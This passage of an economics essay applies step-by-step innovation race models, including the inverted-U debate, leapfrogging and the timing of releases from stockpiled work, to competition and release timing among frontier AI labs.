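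Studies from outside Britain also support the inverted U. *Product Market Competition and the Value of Innovation* reports one for American firms between 1977 and 2005, measuring innovations by their market value instead of counting patents. In a 2018 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Diez, Leigh and Tambunlertchai found that as the margin between price and cost rose among firms in advanced economies, innovation first increased and then decreased. The pattern was stronger among firms close to the technological frontier, which is roughly what Aghion and colleagues would predict.

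Griffith and Van Reenen reviewed this literature in 2021 and concluded that the inverted U "has held up reasonably well", though Griffith co-wrote the original study and so is not a neutral judge. They list supporting studies from South Africa, Switzerland, the Netherlands and France, and contrary ones from Sweden, Japan and the United States. They add that the relationship is on average more positive than negative. That seems right, since the studies agree much more about the rising side of the curve than about the falling side.

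### Re-tests since the Nobel Prize

Aghion and Howitt's Nobel prize in October 2025 led Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, to look at the British study again. In *Questions about statistical claims in paper from recent Nobel prize winners* (2025), he suspected that the falling side of the curve was an artefact of the quadratic that Aghion and colleagues had fitted, since a quadratic with a decreasing slope has to turn down somewhere. A reader of Gelman's blog pointed out that the logarithms of the numbers from 1 to 100 rise all the way, but the quadratic that fits them best peaks at about 82 and then falls.

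Uri Simonsohn, who writes for the research-methods blog Data Colada, argues that fitting a quadratic curve is not a valid test for a U shape and recommends fitting two straight lines instead.

Gelman then reanalyzed the original data in *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025). Without adjustments for industry, the evidence for a curve was very weak. The original method also understated the uncertainty, because patent numbers vary much more than it assumes. Correcting for this roughly tripled the standard error of the coefficient that makes the curve bend, from 29 to 95, while the coefficient itself was −88.

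The inverted U came back once Gelman adjusted for industry. To avoid forcing the curve to turn down, Gelman replaced the quadratic with two straight lines joined by a smooth bend and let the data determine the slope of each. The slope on the right was negative in all 4,000 simulated estimates. A slightly different version of the analysis in Gelman's short report on the re-test, *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025), gave a probability of more than 99% that the curve rises and then falls.

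This answers the objection about quadratic curves, but the result depends on assuming that the curve has the same shape in every industry. Gelman wrote that if you fitted a separate curve to each industry, "there's no way you'd find the U". There were too few observations to estimate separate curves reliably, and only a couple of industries had many observations at the highest levels of competition.

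Aghion and colleagues reported that each of the four most innovative industries showed "part or all" of an inverted U. That is a weak test, because a curve that only rises or only falls would also count as part of an inverted U.

Gelman still doubted the data. The sample consisted of firms with names beginning with A to L, plus all firms with large research budgets. Furniture makers had surprisingly many patents, and electricity and gas companies went from none to many within a few years. It is hard to believe that innovation in those industries changed as much as the patent counts did. Boldrin, Correa and colleagues (2011) reviewed the evidence and concluded that patents hold innovation back. If they are right, patents and innovation could even move in opposite directions.

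The British patent data seem to show an inverted U. It is much less certain that innovation itself follows the same curve, and there is little reason to expect the peak to be at the same level of competition in another country or decade.

### Why a few years of one industry cannot test the curve

The inverted U describes an average over many industries, or over a very long period in one industry. In the model, μ0 and μ1 are long-run shares of time. At any given time an industry is either at parity or not, and its total innovation over the next few years depends heavily on luck. This limits how well the curve applies to a single market, as when The Sling, a publication about competition policy, reproduced the British curve in an article on search engines and AI tools to support the view that monopolists can stifle innovation.

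In the h = 0.2 example, innovation is slower in a price war than at the peak, but luck in the timing of innovations would make the difference very hard to detect. Even someone who could time every tie and every lead exactly would need about 5,500 full cycles at each level of competition for the expected difference to reach two standard errors. With a six-month unit, that would take more than 8,000 years at each level. At h = 0.5, where innovation is 19% faster in a price war than under full collusion, they would need about 140 cycles, or about 200 years, at each level. The four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would be enough for two or three cycles.

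Researchers can shorten the wait by combining data from many industries, as the British study did, but they then have to assume that the industries share the same curve, the assumption Gelman found so important. Hashmi similarly notes in a draft that broad evidence from many industries is not enough to guide policy for a particular one.

AI labs would also be hard to place on the British curve. A company that spends more on training new models than it earns has a negative profit margin, which gives it a competition score above 1. That would mean tougher than perfect competition, even if the company had only two or three serious rivals. The score works best for mature industries, where a low margin usually means that firms are competing on price, because a low margin in a young industry may only mean that firms are investing heavily.

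Studies of single cases do not show how innovation changes across the whole range of competition. Griffith and Van Reenen describe one that found a substantial increase in innovation after the American government broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T. Another, which covered all prosecuted American cartels, found more innovation while the cartels were operating than after the authorities had stopped them. Its author thinks cartel members innovated more because they had more money for research, an effect that is not part of the step-by-step model.

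The model's predictions about each position are more useful for a single industry. If labs at parity start a lasting price war, they should innovate faster immediately, wherever the industry is on the long-run curve. A lab that is behind should slow down if it expects tougher price competition whenever the labs are level. In the h = 0.2 example, going from full collusion to a price war raises the rate of innovation at parity by 56% and lowers the laggard's catch-up rate by 21%, while the long-run total changes by only 2%.

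The difference between how long ties and leads last is also easier to detect. In this example, the average lead in a price war lasts three times as long as the average tie, so about seven of each would be enough for the difference to reach two standard errors. Under full collusion, it would take about 40 of each. Part of the difference arises because two firms are trying to end a tie and only one is trying to end a lead, so the difference alone would not show that firms at parity work harder.

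A better test is to compare how fast a lab advances when it is level with a rival and when it is behind. Several labs compete at the frontier, so there are more ties and leads to observe than in a market with two firms, and comparing a lab with itself removes many of the differences between companies. The comparison has to allow for copying, because a laggard gets some steps for free. Under full collusion, the laggard in the example advances faster than a level firm (0.525 compared with 0.411) even though it does less research. In a price war it advances more slowly (0.416 compared with 0.641). The two speeds are equal exactly at the peak of the inverted U, so in the one-step model a laggard that advances more slowly than level firms is a sign that more competition would no longer speed up the industry as a whole.

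## What changes when leads are long, rivals are many or laggards can leapfrog

The one-step model cannot show how a firm with a long lead behaves, because the leader in that model gains nothing by moving further ahead. In their 2001 model, Aghion and colleagues let the gap between two firms grow without limit, which gives the leader a reason to do research. How much research it does depends heavily on how easily its rival can catch up.

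### How effort changes with the size of the lead

The two firms in the 2001 model sell slightly different products, so a firm that is behind keeps some of its customers. The model measures competition by how readily customers switch between the products, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, each firm earns half of the industry's sales whatever its technology. At 1, the products are identical and the firms fight the same price war as in the one-step model.

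The table shows each firm's profit as a share of industry sales when γ is 1.5.

| Firm's position | 2 behind | 1 behind | Level | 1 ahead | 2 ahead | 3 ahead | 4 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar products (competition 0.8) | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Identical products (competition 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

When rivals' products are similar, a firm's profit follows an S-shaped curve as it moves from behind to ahead. The curve is almost flat when the firm is far behind, rises steeply around parity, and levels off when the firm is far ahead, because no firm can earn more than the industry's total sales. If the products are identical, the bottom of the curve is completely flat, and each further step ahead adds two-thirds as much profit as the one before.

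A laggard in this model closes any gap with a single innovation. That makes the value equation for a leader m steps ahead

rVm = πm + nm(Vm+1 − Vm) + (n−m + h)(V0 − Vm) − nm²/2

The only new term, compared with the one-step model, is the second, which is the expected gain from extending the lead. The leader's best effort is nm = Vm+1 − Vm, the value of one more step. If firms are very patient, subtracting the equation for a level firm from the equation for a leader one step ahead gives

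n0²/2 + h·n0 = π1 − π0 + n1²/2

The last term is zero in the one-step model. Here it is positive because a firm that breaks the tie can then pull further ahead, so level firms work harder than in the one-step model. The equation also implies that a level firm works harder than a leader unless copying is easy.

Solving the equations for the price-war example of the earlier sections (γ = 1.5, h = 0.2, very patient firms) gives these efforts:

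| | Laggard | Level | 1 ahead | 2 ahead | 3 ahead | 4 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead limited to one step | 0.216 | 0.641 | 0 | – | – | – |
| No limit | 0.253 | 0.731 | 0.401 | 0.282 | 0.196 | 0.135 |

If the unit of time were six months, a firm's average wait for its next step would be about 8 months at parity, 15 months with a one-step lead and 31 months with a three-step lead. A lab that released each step immediately would therefore release less often as its lead grew.

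In this example, the laggard earns nothing while it is behind, and one success always brings it level, so its effort is the same at every gap. When products differ, a laggard's profit falls as the gap grows, so it has more to gain from catching up and works harder.

Removing the limit also corrects the one-step model's odd prediction that the best technology advances only during ties. In the example, leaders produce about 42% of advances in the best technology, which improves every 10 months on average instead of every 19.

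### Competition and copying in the 2001 model

Aghion and colleagues solved the model numerically with values that roughly fit the post-war American economy: steps of 13.5%, growth of 2% a year and research spending of 2.5% of output. Tougher competition nearly always raised growth. It lowered growth only when they made the steps far too large to match actual growth and research spending. The one-step model produces an inverted U over a wide range of copying rates, but in this model the inverted U is an exception, probably because leaders keep innovating, so the industry loses less when it spends less time at parity.

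A little copying usually raises growth, because laggards draw level more often and level firms do the most research, but it can reduce growth when competition is close to its maximum. A lot of copying always lowers growth. As the copying rate h rises without limit, any lead disappears almost at once, so nobody has a reason to do research and growth falls to zero.

These results suggest that occasional leaks of methods to rival AI labs could speed up the industry, but that rapid and complete copying would slow it down. The model leaves out secrecy, and a lab that hides its advances would change how fast rivals can copy them.

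### When a leader presses on

The result that leaders put in less effort as their lead grows depends on the assumption that a laggard can close any gap with one innovation. Under that assumption, a leader ten steps ahead is no safer than a leader one step ahead, and extra steps bring it only extra profit. If a laggard has to catch up one step at a time, extra steps also make the lead last longer.

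Aghion and colleagues tried a version between these extremes, in which a laggard's chance of catching up shrinks with every step it falls behind. Leaders and tied firms did more research than in the main model, laggards did less, and ties became rarer.

A small example shows how large the difference can be. It keeps the price war, γ = 1.5 and h = 0.2, but limits the gap to two steps to make the equations easy to solve.

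| | One success closes any gap | One success closes one step |
|---|---|---|
| Effort of a level firm | 0.71 | 1.31 |
| Effort of a leader one step ahead | 0.36 | 1.25 |
| Effort of a laggard one step behind | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Effort of a laggard two steps behind | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Share of time the firms are two steps apart | 34% | 71% |

When catching up is slow, a leader one step ahead puts almost as much effort into research as a firm level with its rival, because a second step would put it nearly out of reach. A laggard tries hard when it is one step behind but cuts its effort by two-thirds when it falls two behind. When the firms are level, each spends 0.85 per unit of time on research, while the whole industry's sales are 1, and both accept heavy losses to avoid falling behind.

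Economists have studied such races since the 1980s. In Harris and Vickers's 1987 model, firms make uncertain progress towards a finishing line. Steinmetz (2008) explains in *Competition, Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* that races with a definite end usually lead to increasing dominance, where the leading firm tends to pull further ahead.

Budd, Harris and Vickers removed the finishing line in 1993 but kept a limit on the gap between the firms. They found that the gap tends to move in whichever direction raises the two firms' combined profit, which usually means it widens. In the profit table above, two firms with similar products earn 0.33 between them when level and 0.47 when two steps apart. The leader has more to gain from a wider gap than the laggard has to lose, so it will generally spend more on widening the gap than the laggard spends on closing it.

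*A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004) models an endless race in which a firm can be any number of steps ahead. A firm invests when it is far enough ahead to secure a durable lead, and also when it is behind, to regain the lead or stop its rival from getting out of reach. Competition is not generally fiercest when the firms are closest, which is the clearest challenge to the prediction that effort peaks at parity. However, Hörner did not model how the firms compete for customers.

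In Daron Acemoglu and Ufuk Akcigit's growth model, published in 2012, patent protection can depend on the size of the lead. In the 2006 draft, a laggard that innovates successfully draws level with the leader or overtakes it, as in the 2001 model. The published paper also has a version in which laggards catch up slowly, step by step. Steinmetz reports that the best policy in the 2006 draft gives firms stronger protection the further ahead they are. Firms with long leads then keep innovating because a longer lead is also safer, and firms with short leads keep innovating to gain the better protection.

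Piazza and Zheng (2019), in *Innovate to Lead or Innovate to Prevail*, assume that a follower one step behind can leapfrog the leader, but that a follower two steps behind finds innovation too expensive. In some equilibria, a leader one step ahead therefore does research only to gain a second step. Once it succeeds, the follower gives up and the leader stops too, since nobody threatens it. Innovation resumes only when the lead wears away for outside reasons, such as a patent expiring. An economy with many industries in this state grows slowly, even though its leaders sometimes do a lot of research.

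Piazza and Zheng also studied leading firms in ten research-intensive American industries between 1962 and 2018. Leaders' research rose with their advantage at first, then fell once they had more than half the market or had led for at least ten years. This fits the theory, but research may also have fallen because industries that had kept the same leader for ten years were running out of easy ideas.

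Steinmetz concludes that with step-by-step catch-up, a leader's effort always rises with its lead and a laggard always works harder than a level firm. This seems mistaken. Level firms earn no profit in that model, so if laggards worked harder than level firms, the level firms would lose money on average, which they could avoid by doing no research. Steinmetz also argues, more plausibly, that past research makes a firm's future research more productive, so an experienced leader can afford to spend less for a while.

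The size of a lab's lead is therefore not enough to predict whether it will slow its releases. A leader has little reason to build a longer lead if rivals can jump to the frontier with one good training run. But if rivals have to repeat most of the leader's work, the leader should push hardest while its lead is short and relax only once they are no longer a threat.

### Intel with and without AMD

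Computer chips are a rare chance to study these incentives in a market with two main firms. Intel and AMD sold about 95% of the processors in personal computers, and anyone could measure a chip's quality by timing it on standard tasks. *Does AMD spur Intel to innovate more?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) uses 48 quarters of data from 1993 to 2004 on the two firms' prices, costs, sales, research spending and chip speeds, along with surveys of the computers people already owned.

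Intel faced AMD throughout that period, so the data could not show directly what Intel would have done alone. Goettler and Gordon built a model in which both firms choose prices and research spending each quarter, and customers decide whether to buy a new chip or keep their old one. They chose values for the model's seven main parameters to match 15 features of the data, such as average prices and the speed of innovation. They then removed AMD and simulated the industry again.

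With both Intel and AMD in the market, the best chip improved by a 20% step 0.599 times per quarter, or once every 5.0 months on average. With Intel alone, the rate was 4.2% higher, at 0.624 steps per quarter, which shortened the average wait by about six days, to 4.8 months. Customers were still better off with AMD in the market, by about $12 billion a year, because prices were lower.

In this model, Intel innovates even without a rival because chips last. In 2004, 82% of personal computers bought replaced an older one. A customer who owns a good chip buys another only if the new one is much better, so Intel competes with the chips it has already sold. A monopolist can also charge more for each upgrade, which increases the reward for research. When Goettler and Gordon replaced AMD with an exact copy of Intel, innovation dropped to 0.501 steps per quarter because the two firms competed away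 much of that reward.

The 4.2% estimate is fragile. A formal test rejected the model's fit to the data, as often happens with models this detailed. The ranking also changes with the assumptions. Two firms innovate faster than one if they ignore the effect of today's price on tomorrow's sales, if the number of customers grows quickly, or if customers care a lot about quality and little about price.

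The result also depends on how much the leader's advances make a laggard's own research more productive. When this benefit was set at 30% to 40% of its estimated size, the simulated market with two equal firms innovated slightly faster than the monopoly. With no benefit, the discouraged follower reappeared, this time in a model with realistic prices and customers. The firms competed fiercely until one fell seven steps behind and gave up, and the leader then slowed down.

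### Chips compared with AI subscriptions

Customers subscribe to an AI model or pay for each use, so they keep paying for the old model even if the lab releases nothing new. A chip maker that released nothing new would soon run out of buyers, because its customers own the chips they have bought. A lab without rivals would therefore lack the main incentive that kept Intel innovating in the simulation. It might still improve its models to raise prices or attract new users. But Goettler and Gordon note that a monopolist selling goods that do not last would eventually stop innovating, once customers could pay no more for quality.

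Downloadable models are more like chips, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep using it without paying its developer again. Every lab therefore has to offer paying customers something better than the models they can already download. This pressure comes mainly from other developers' models, and it would remain even if one lab dominated subscriptions.

The AI market has also grown quickly, and in the Intel model fast growth favours two firms over one. For these reasons, the finding that a monopolist innovates faster probably does not apply to AI labs.

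A later model, in Goettler and Gordon (2013), *Competition and product innovation in dynamic oligopoly*, fits subscriptions better because customers choose a product afresh in every period. Firms can also enter and leave the market. Innovation first rises and then falls as customers become more willing to switch. When they switch very readily, the best product takes nearly the whole market. In one set of results with two firms, a laggard four steps behind stops investing and eventually leaves the market. The leader invests heavily when its lead is threatened and invests less as the gap widens.

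If there is even a small chance that a new firm will enter with a product as good as the leader's, the leader keeps innovating after it has beaten its existing rivals. A lead over the other established AI labs would be a weaker reason to slow down if a well-funded newcomer could start near the frontier.

### More than two firms

The frontier has several labs, and adding rivals differs from making two rivals compete harder. *Stepwise Innovation by an Oligopoly* (Gilbert, Riis and Riis, 2017) extends the step-by-step models to any number of firms, with a maximum gap of one step. Several firms can share the lead. When one of them advances, it becomes the sole leader and all the others are one step behind.

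When products differ, as in the 2001 model, going from three firms to two cuts innovation by about 16% if customers are moderately willing to switch and by about 20% if they are very willing. Innovation is highest with three firms in the first case and five in the second. Adding more firms makes little difference or slows innovation slightly.

When products are identical, as in the 2005 model, more firms typically mean more innovation. If laggards get no special help in catching up, adding a third firm raises innovation, while tougher price competition between two firms lowers it by about 10%.

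The two cases differ in how the number of rivals affects incremental profit, which is what a firm gains by becoming the sole leader. When products are identical, the firms at the frontier split the profit, so each earns less as their number grows, but a sole leader earns the same however many laggards it has. More rivals therefore increase the gain from becoming the sole leader. When products differ, every laggard keeps some customers, so more rivals also reduce a sole leader's profit.

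AI models are close but not identical substitutes for many tasks, which puts the labs nearer the first case. Gilbert and colleagues chose their parameters to represent typical industries, so the peak at three to five firms is not a recommended number of labs. Their more general result is that losing a rival matters much more when only three remain than when there are six or seven.

Cavenaile, Celik and Tian (2023), in *Are Markups Too High?*, let the number of large firms change over time. Small firms can join the top group by innovating, and a large firm that falls too far behind drops out of it. In the model, as in American data, innovation is highest in moderately concentrated industries and, within an industry, among firms with medium relative sales. The pattern within industries fits models in which dominant firms innovate less, though a firm's sales are only a rough guide to its technical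 lead.

With more than two firms, a firm's position depends on more than one gap. A lab in second place might be two months behind the leader and one month ahead of the third lab. It then has both a laggard's motive to catch up and a threatened leader's motive to stay ahead, and together these could lead it to work harder than either firm would in a two-firm market.

### When a laggard can pass the leader

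AI labs often overtake the public leader with a single release, which the basic step-by-step models rule out. *Catching-up or leapfrogging?* (Encaoua and Ulph, 2000) allows it. In this model, a laggard whose research succeeds draws level with the leader, or moves one step ahead if it has also understood the leader's latest technology. The probability of such a leap is θ. The maximum gap is still one step, so the leader does no research.

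They solved the model for firms that compete fiercely when level. The units are arbitrary, so only the comparisons matter.

| Probability of a leap, θ | Effort of a level firm | Effort of a laggard | Share of time at parity | Speed of the best technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 0.74 | 18% | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 1.17 | 0.88 | 16% | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0% | 1.02 |

As leaps become more likely, a laggard works harder because it can win the lead itself instead of a costly tie. A level firm works less hard because a rival's leap could turn any lead it gains into a deficit. When every success is a leap, ties disappear and the best technology advances 67% faster than when no success is a leap. The laggard then works slightly harder than a level firm would.

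Leapfrogging can also reverse the Schumpeterian effect. If a leap is likely enough, parity matters less to the laggard, and tougher competition makes it put more effort into research. Aghion and colleagues note, however, that their results would barely change if a successful laggard gained a sufficiently small lead.

Whether a laggard can leap ahead may also determine whether it stays in the race. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a follower that cannot jump ahead drops out, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. Followers may also turn to riskier research. In *Two Ways to the Top*, a firm far behind switches to an unconventional method that could take it past the leader. Making that method cheaper raises the follower's effort when the gap is large but lowers it when the gap is small, because falling far behind then does less harm. In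 *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), a follower close to giving up makes a risky move however poor the move's prospects, and the leader sometimes makes the same move to prevent a surprise.

A lab close to falling behind the frontier might therefore bet on an unusual design instead of training a larger version of what its rivals sell. Its releases could become rarer and less predictable even if it did as much research as before.

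When one lab's public model overtakes another's, that is only weak evidence that its research skipped a step. Suppose Lab A's public model is at step 5 and Lab B's is at step 4. Lab B reaches step 5 in its own research but doesn't release that model, and three months later it releases one at step 6. Customers see Lab B go from one step behind to one step ahead, although its research never skipped a step. Labs that hold back advances in this way will appear to leapfrog each other even if their research follows the step-by-step model exactly.

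## When a lab releases what it has already built

To predict release dates, the step-by-step models must also include a lab's decision about when to release what it has already built.

A lab earns extra profit by releasing a better model. But it has to pay to prepare the model for the public, advertise it and find chips to run it on, and the release also helps imitators. If the lab expects to finish another step soon, it may prefer to wait and sell both steps in one release. It should release when the extra profit outweighs the combined effect of these expenses, the help to imitators and the benefit of waiting.

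A lab can also release a system to some people before others. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a lab that first gives a new system only to people who defend computers against hackers. The lab chooses the length of this head start by weighing the defenders' benefit against what it loses by delaying the public release.

### A leader whose rival stands still

The release costs in this example are invented. The leader earns the price-war profit from the earlier sections. With γ = 1.5 and a public lead of m steps, that profit is 1 − (2/3)^m of the industry's sales. The leader's rival does not advance. A release is worthwhile only if it raises the leader's profit by at least 0.2. This threshold equals the interest on a one-off release cost of 2 at an interest rate of 10% per unit of time.

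| Public lead before the release | Profit before | Smallest stock worth releasing | Profit after | Smallest stock if a release must add 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 step | 0.33 | 1 step |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1 step | 0.56 | 2 steps |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2 steps | 0.80 | 3 steps |
| 3 | 0.70 | 3 steps | 0.91 | 5 steps |
| 4 | 0.80 | No release pays | – | No release pays |

Because each step ahead adds less profit than the one before, the lab has to put more steps into each release as its lead grows. At a lead of four steps, it is so close to earning all of the industry's sales that even an enormous advance would add slightly less than 0.2 to its profit.

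Suppose the lab starts level with its rival and finishes a step every three months. It releases after 3, 6 and 12 months and then stops releasing, although its research never slows down. If releasing costs it another 0.05 by helping imitators, the last column applies, and it releases after 3, 9 and 24 months. A modest change in the cost of releasing can therefore greatly change the release schedule.

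The lab may also do less research as its lead grows, as leaders do in the 2001 model. With the research efforts calculated earlier for that model and a time unit of six months, the waits for the three releases would average about 8, 15 and 52 months. These averages are rough, because the efforts were calculated for a lab that sells each step immediately.

A leader that has been holding back finished work may release it when a rival starts advancing again. Suppose the leader is four steps ahead in public and has built two more steps that it hasn't released. The rival releases one step, which cuts the lead to three. Releasing the two steps would now add 0.16, so the leader still waits. After the rival releases another step, releasing them would add 0.25, and the leader releases both at once.

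The leader in this example releases as soon as the gain reaches 0.2, without considering what it could save by waiting. If the release cost is 2, the interest rate is 10%, and each step takes two units of time on average, a lab that planned ahead would wait until it had three steps before its first release, then build six more before its second. Its plan would initially be worth about 3.1 after release costs, compared with 1.5 for the lab that does not plan ahead. The simpler rule is best only when new steps are so rare that waiting for another is not worthwhile. However, waiting this long is safe only if no rival is about to release something better.

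### When the old model still sells

A new product also takes sales from the firm's old one. *Delaying Product Introduction* (Gezer, 2019) studies a monopolist that has finished a better product and must pay a fixed cost to introduce it. The firm introduces the product immediately if it has little capacity for making the old one. If it has more, it waits and first cuts production of the old product so that the two compete less. If both the old capacity and the introduction cost are large enough, it never introduces the new product.

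Gezer assumes that the firm cannot use its old capacity to make the new product. That is realistic for hard disks and solid-state drives, the products Gezer used to calibrate the model. An AI lab can move its chips from one AI model to another, so this reason for delay is probably weaker for AI.

*Delaying Product Introduction in a Duopoly* (Dawid and Gezer, 2019) adds a rival that sells only the old product. The innovator now introduces its new product in fewer cases than a monopolist would, but when it does, it waits less. The rival has no new product, so it can't introduce one first. The innovator waits longer if the introduction costs more, or if either firm has more capacity for the old product. A rival that is stronger in the old product can therefore delay the release of the new one.

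### Why a laggard may skip a release

In a price war, a lab one step behind gains nothing by catching up. If it waits until it has built two steps, it can release them together, pass the leader and earn 0.33.

In the original step-by-step models, a lab that is behind has to catch up with the leader before it can take the lead. A lab that can delay releasing its advances still has to reach the leader's level in research, but it doesn't have to sell a product at that level, so its products can go straight from behind the leader's to ahead of them.

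Product differences encourage a laggard to make cheap releases. They can also discourage expensive ones, because a laggard with its own loyal customers has less to gain from overtaking. In the earlier example with similar products, a lab one step behind earns 0.09 of industry sales and a lab level with its rival earns 0.17. If a release has to add only 0.05, the laggard should release its first step immediately. If it has to add 0.2, the laggard needs three steps, because passing the leader by a single step adds only 0.19. With identical products, the laggard needs two steps in both cases.

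### Two firms that both stockpile research

In 2017 the economist Ron Borkovsky published a model in which two firms each build up a stock of unreleased improvements and choose when to release them. Borkovsky had consumer products such as nappies and toothpaste in mind, but the model also covers much of what an AI lab has to decide.

Three numbers describe the industry at any time: the difference in quality between the two products on sale, and each firm's stock of unreleased improvements. For AI labs, these are the public gap and the two unreleased stocks. If the products are equally good and each firm has four improvements in stock, the state is (0, 4, 4). The public gap can reach 20 in either direction and each stock can reach 10, so there are 4,961 possible states. Borkovsky computed how much each firm would invest, and how likely it would be to release, in every state.

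Each period lasts four months. At the start, both firms see all three numbers, and each privately learns how much a release would cost it that period. They set prices, sell their products and earn profits. Then they simultaneously decide whether to release.

A release empties the firm's stock, but some improvements may fail, because they don't work properly or customers don't value them. If only the first firm releases in state (0, 4, 4) and three of its four improvements succeed, the new state is (3, 0, 4). Finally, both firms choose how much to spend on research, and each can add at most one improvement to its stock before the next period.

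The outcome depends on how much customers' tastes differ, which determines how many customers the worse product keeps.

| Differences in taste | How the firms behave | Average public lead after ten years (maximum 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | They race for the lead until one gives up | 15.9 |
| Moderate | Mild races, with periods of restraint | 9.8 |
| Large | Restraint in one equilibrium, fierce competition over large leads in two others | 6.8, 1.4 or 3.6 |

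When tastes differ little, firms with equally good products and similar stocks spend heavily on research and release often. A firm can win this race without releasing anything, because a rival that sees a much larger stock expects to fall behind soon and stops investing. In state (0, 6, 2), for example, the firm with six improvements has a 43% chance of releasing each period, and its rival has a 4% chance. Once the rival has given up, the leader cuts its research and releases less often.

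Firms in a close race release early partly because a release can fail. If the first firm successfully releases its one improvement in state (0, 1, 1), the state becomes (1, 0, 1). The two firms have still made equal progress, counting both released and unreleased improvements, but the first firm's improvement is already earning money, while the second firm's could still fail. This discourages the second firm from investing. When Borkovsky removed the uncertainty about whether improvements would succeed, firms hurried their releases much less.

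When tastes differ moderately, the firms sometimes hold back, which Borkovsky calls accommodation. Suppose the products are equally good, but one firm has at least three improvements in stock and the other has one. The leader slows its research and waits to release until doing so is cheap. The follower almost stops investing, because if it made a second improvement, the leader would step up its research and become more likely to release. The leader's stock deters the follower only while it remains unreleased. Both firms benefit from the restraint because the leader saves money and the follower loses customers more slowly.

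When tastes differ a lot, a follower has more to gain from catching up, and a large lead in unreleased improvements can set off fierce competition. The firm with the large stock becomes likely to release it, and both firms sharply increase their research. The follower spends more than the leader and usually narrows the gap. Both firms expect this, so neither tries hard to build a large lead. Borkovsky found neither this pattern nor accommodation in a version of the model where firms release every improvement immediately.

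A higher release cost can make releases more frequent. It makes catching up more expensive for a follower, so a lead is safer and firms compete harder to win it. Past a certain point, though, a higher cost discourages both firms.

The market for web browsers went through a similar sequence. From 1995 to 2001, Microsoft and Netscape released twelve versions of their browsers between them. By 2001 Microsoft had about 90% of users, and it did not release another version until 2006, after Firefox had begun to win users from it. Borkovsky sees a resemblance to the model's races but thinks the cause was different, since web developers designed sites for the most popular browser, which then attracted still more users.

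Two of the model's assumptions fit AI labs poorly. The first is that each firm can see its rival's stock. A follower that doesn't know what the leader has in reserve cannot respond to the threat that the leader will release it, so periods of restraint seem less likely among secretive labs. A lab may also have a reason to announce an AI model it is not yet selling, since a visible stock may discourage rivals.

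The second assumption is that the market does not grow. Every customer buys one of the two products, so a lab's better version can only take customers from the rival or lead its own customers to pay more. In a growing market, a release can also attract people who used neither product. That gives a dominant lab a reason to keep releasing after its rival has given up.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

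Other models assume that firms keep their progress private. *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2016) models several firms that work on the same innovation and can't see whether another has made a breakthrough. After a breakthrough, a firm can patent immediately or keep improving the invention, but the first patent by any firm ends the race.

Let W(T) be the value of winning with an invention that the firm has improved for a time T, and B(T) the value left to a firm that a rival has beaten. Each of the N rivals makes breakthroughs at the rate λ, research costs c per unit of time, and the interest rate is r. The firm should stop improving its invention and patent it when

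rW(T) = W′(T) − c − Nλ[W(T) − B(T)]

The left-hand side is the interest the firm gives up by waiting a little longer. The right-hand side is the value that further improvement adds, W′(T), minus the running cost and the expected loss from being beaten. That expected loss is the chance that a rival finishes first times what the firm would lose.

A hypothetical example shows how much the last term can matter. Suppose the invention's value grows with the square root of the time spent improving it, research has no running cost and a beaten firm gets nothing. The rule then gives T = 1/(2(r + Nλ)). At an interest rate of 10% a year, a firm with no rivals waits five years. If rivals each make one breakthrough a year on average, a firm with one rival waits about five and a half months. A firm with three rivals waits less than two months, and its invention is worth about 40% less at release than that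 of the firm with one rival.

Hopenhayn and Squintani call this pressure the fear of pre-emption. They mention Alexander Graham Bell, who knew that others were working on a telephone and applied for a patent before his own telephone was finished. In a version of their model fitted to American seed breeding in the late 1980s, the best research time for society was 43% longer than the time firms spent.

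An AI lab that comes second can release a better model later, so it loses less than these firms do and should be willing to wait longer than the example implies. The rule depends on the number of rivals and their usual speed, not on their actual progress. If labs cannot see each other's unreleased models, a rival's progress should affect a lab's release date only once the lab learns of it, perhaps from a release, an announcement or a leak.

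*Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) studies researchers who make private breakthroughs and decide how long to let their ideas mature before publishing. When researchers differ in ability, the more efficient ones always let their ideas mature longer than their less efficient opponents. A likely reason is that a fast researcher with a slow opponent runs less risk of being beaten. By the same reasoning, the strongest lab might wait longest to release a finished model. It need not release models less often, since a constant delay doesn't change the time between releases.

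Secrecy can also stop a rival from changing its plans. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models two firms that can develop a product with an old method or first look for a faster one. Suppose that, on average, the old method takes 12 months, while finding the new method takes five months and using it takes another four. The new method is faster overall, but once one firm finds it, the other has a 25% chance of winning if it switches to the old method at once and a 22% chance if it keeps looking. The other firm should switch, but it can respond to the discovery only if it knows about it.

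Kim and Poggi find that firms hide such discoveries when the prize for winning is large and the law strongly protects firms that were secretly using an invention before someone else patented it. Similarly, news of a rival's breakthrough could prompt an AI lab to release a product built with existing methods instead of finishing a more ambitious one.

Whether a leader gains by revealing its progress depends on whether it can discourage its rival. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* finds that when development is cheap and competition is not too strong, the follower carries on whatever it learns. Disclosure can then only help the follower, so the leader stays silent. In *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016), firms stop disclosing intermediate successes after a certain point in the race. These results count against the idea that labs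 will usually reveal unreleased work to discourage rivals. A lab with well-funded competitors would probably do better to keep quiet.

A long delay before release can also hide a large change in the internal gap. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that a firm's internal models become public after a fixed delay that the firm does not choose. If two firms are developing at half speed and the delay is six months, a firm that secretly switches to full speed gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before the other can notice.

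### Predictions for release dates

Together, the models of research effort and release give four predictions for frontier AI labs.

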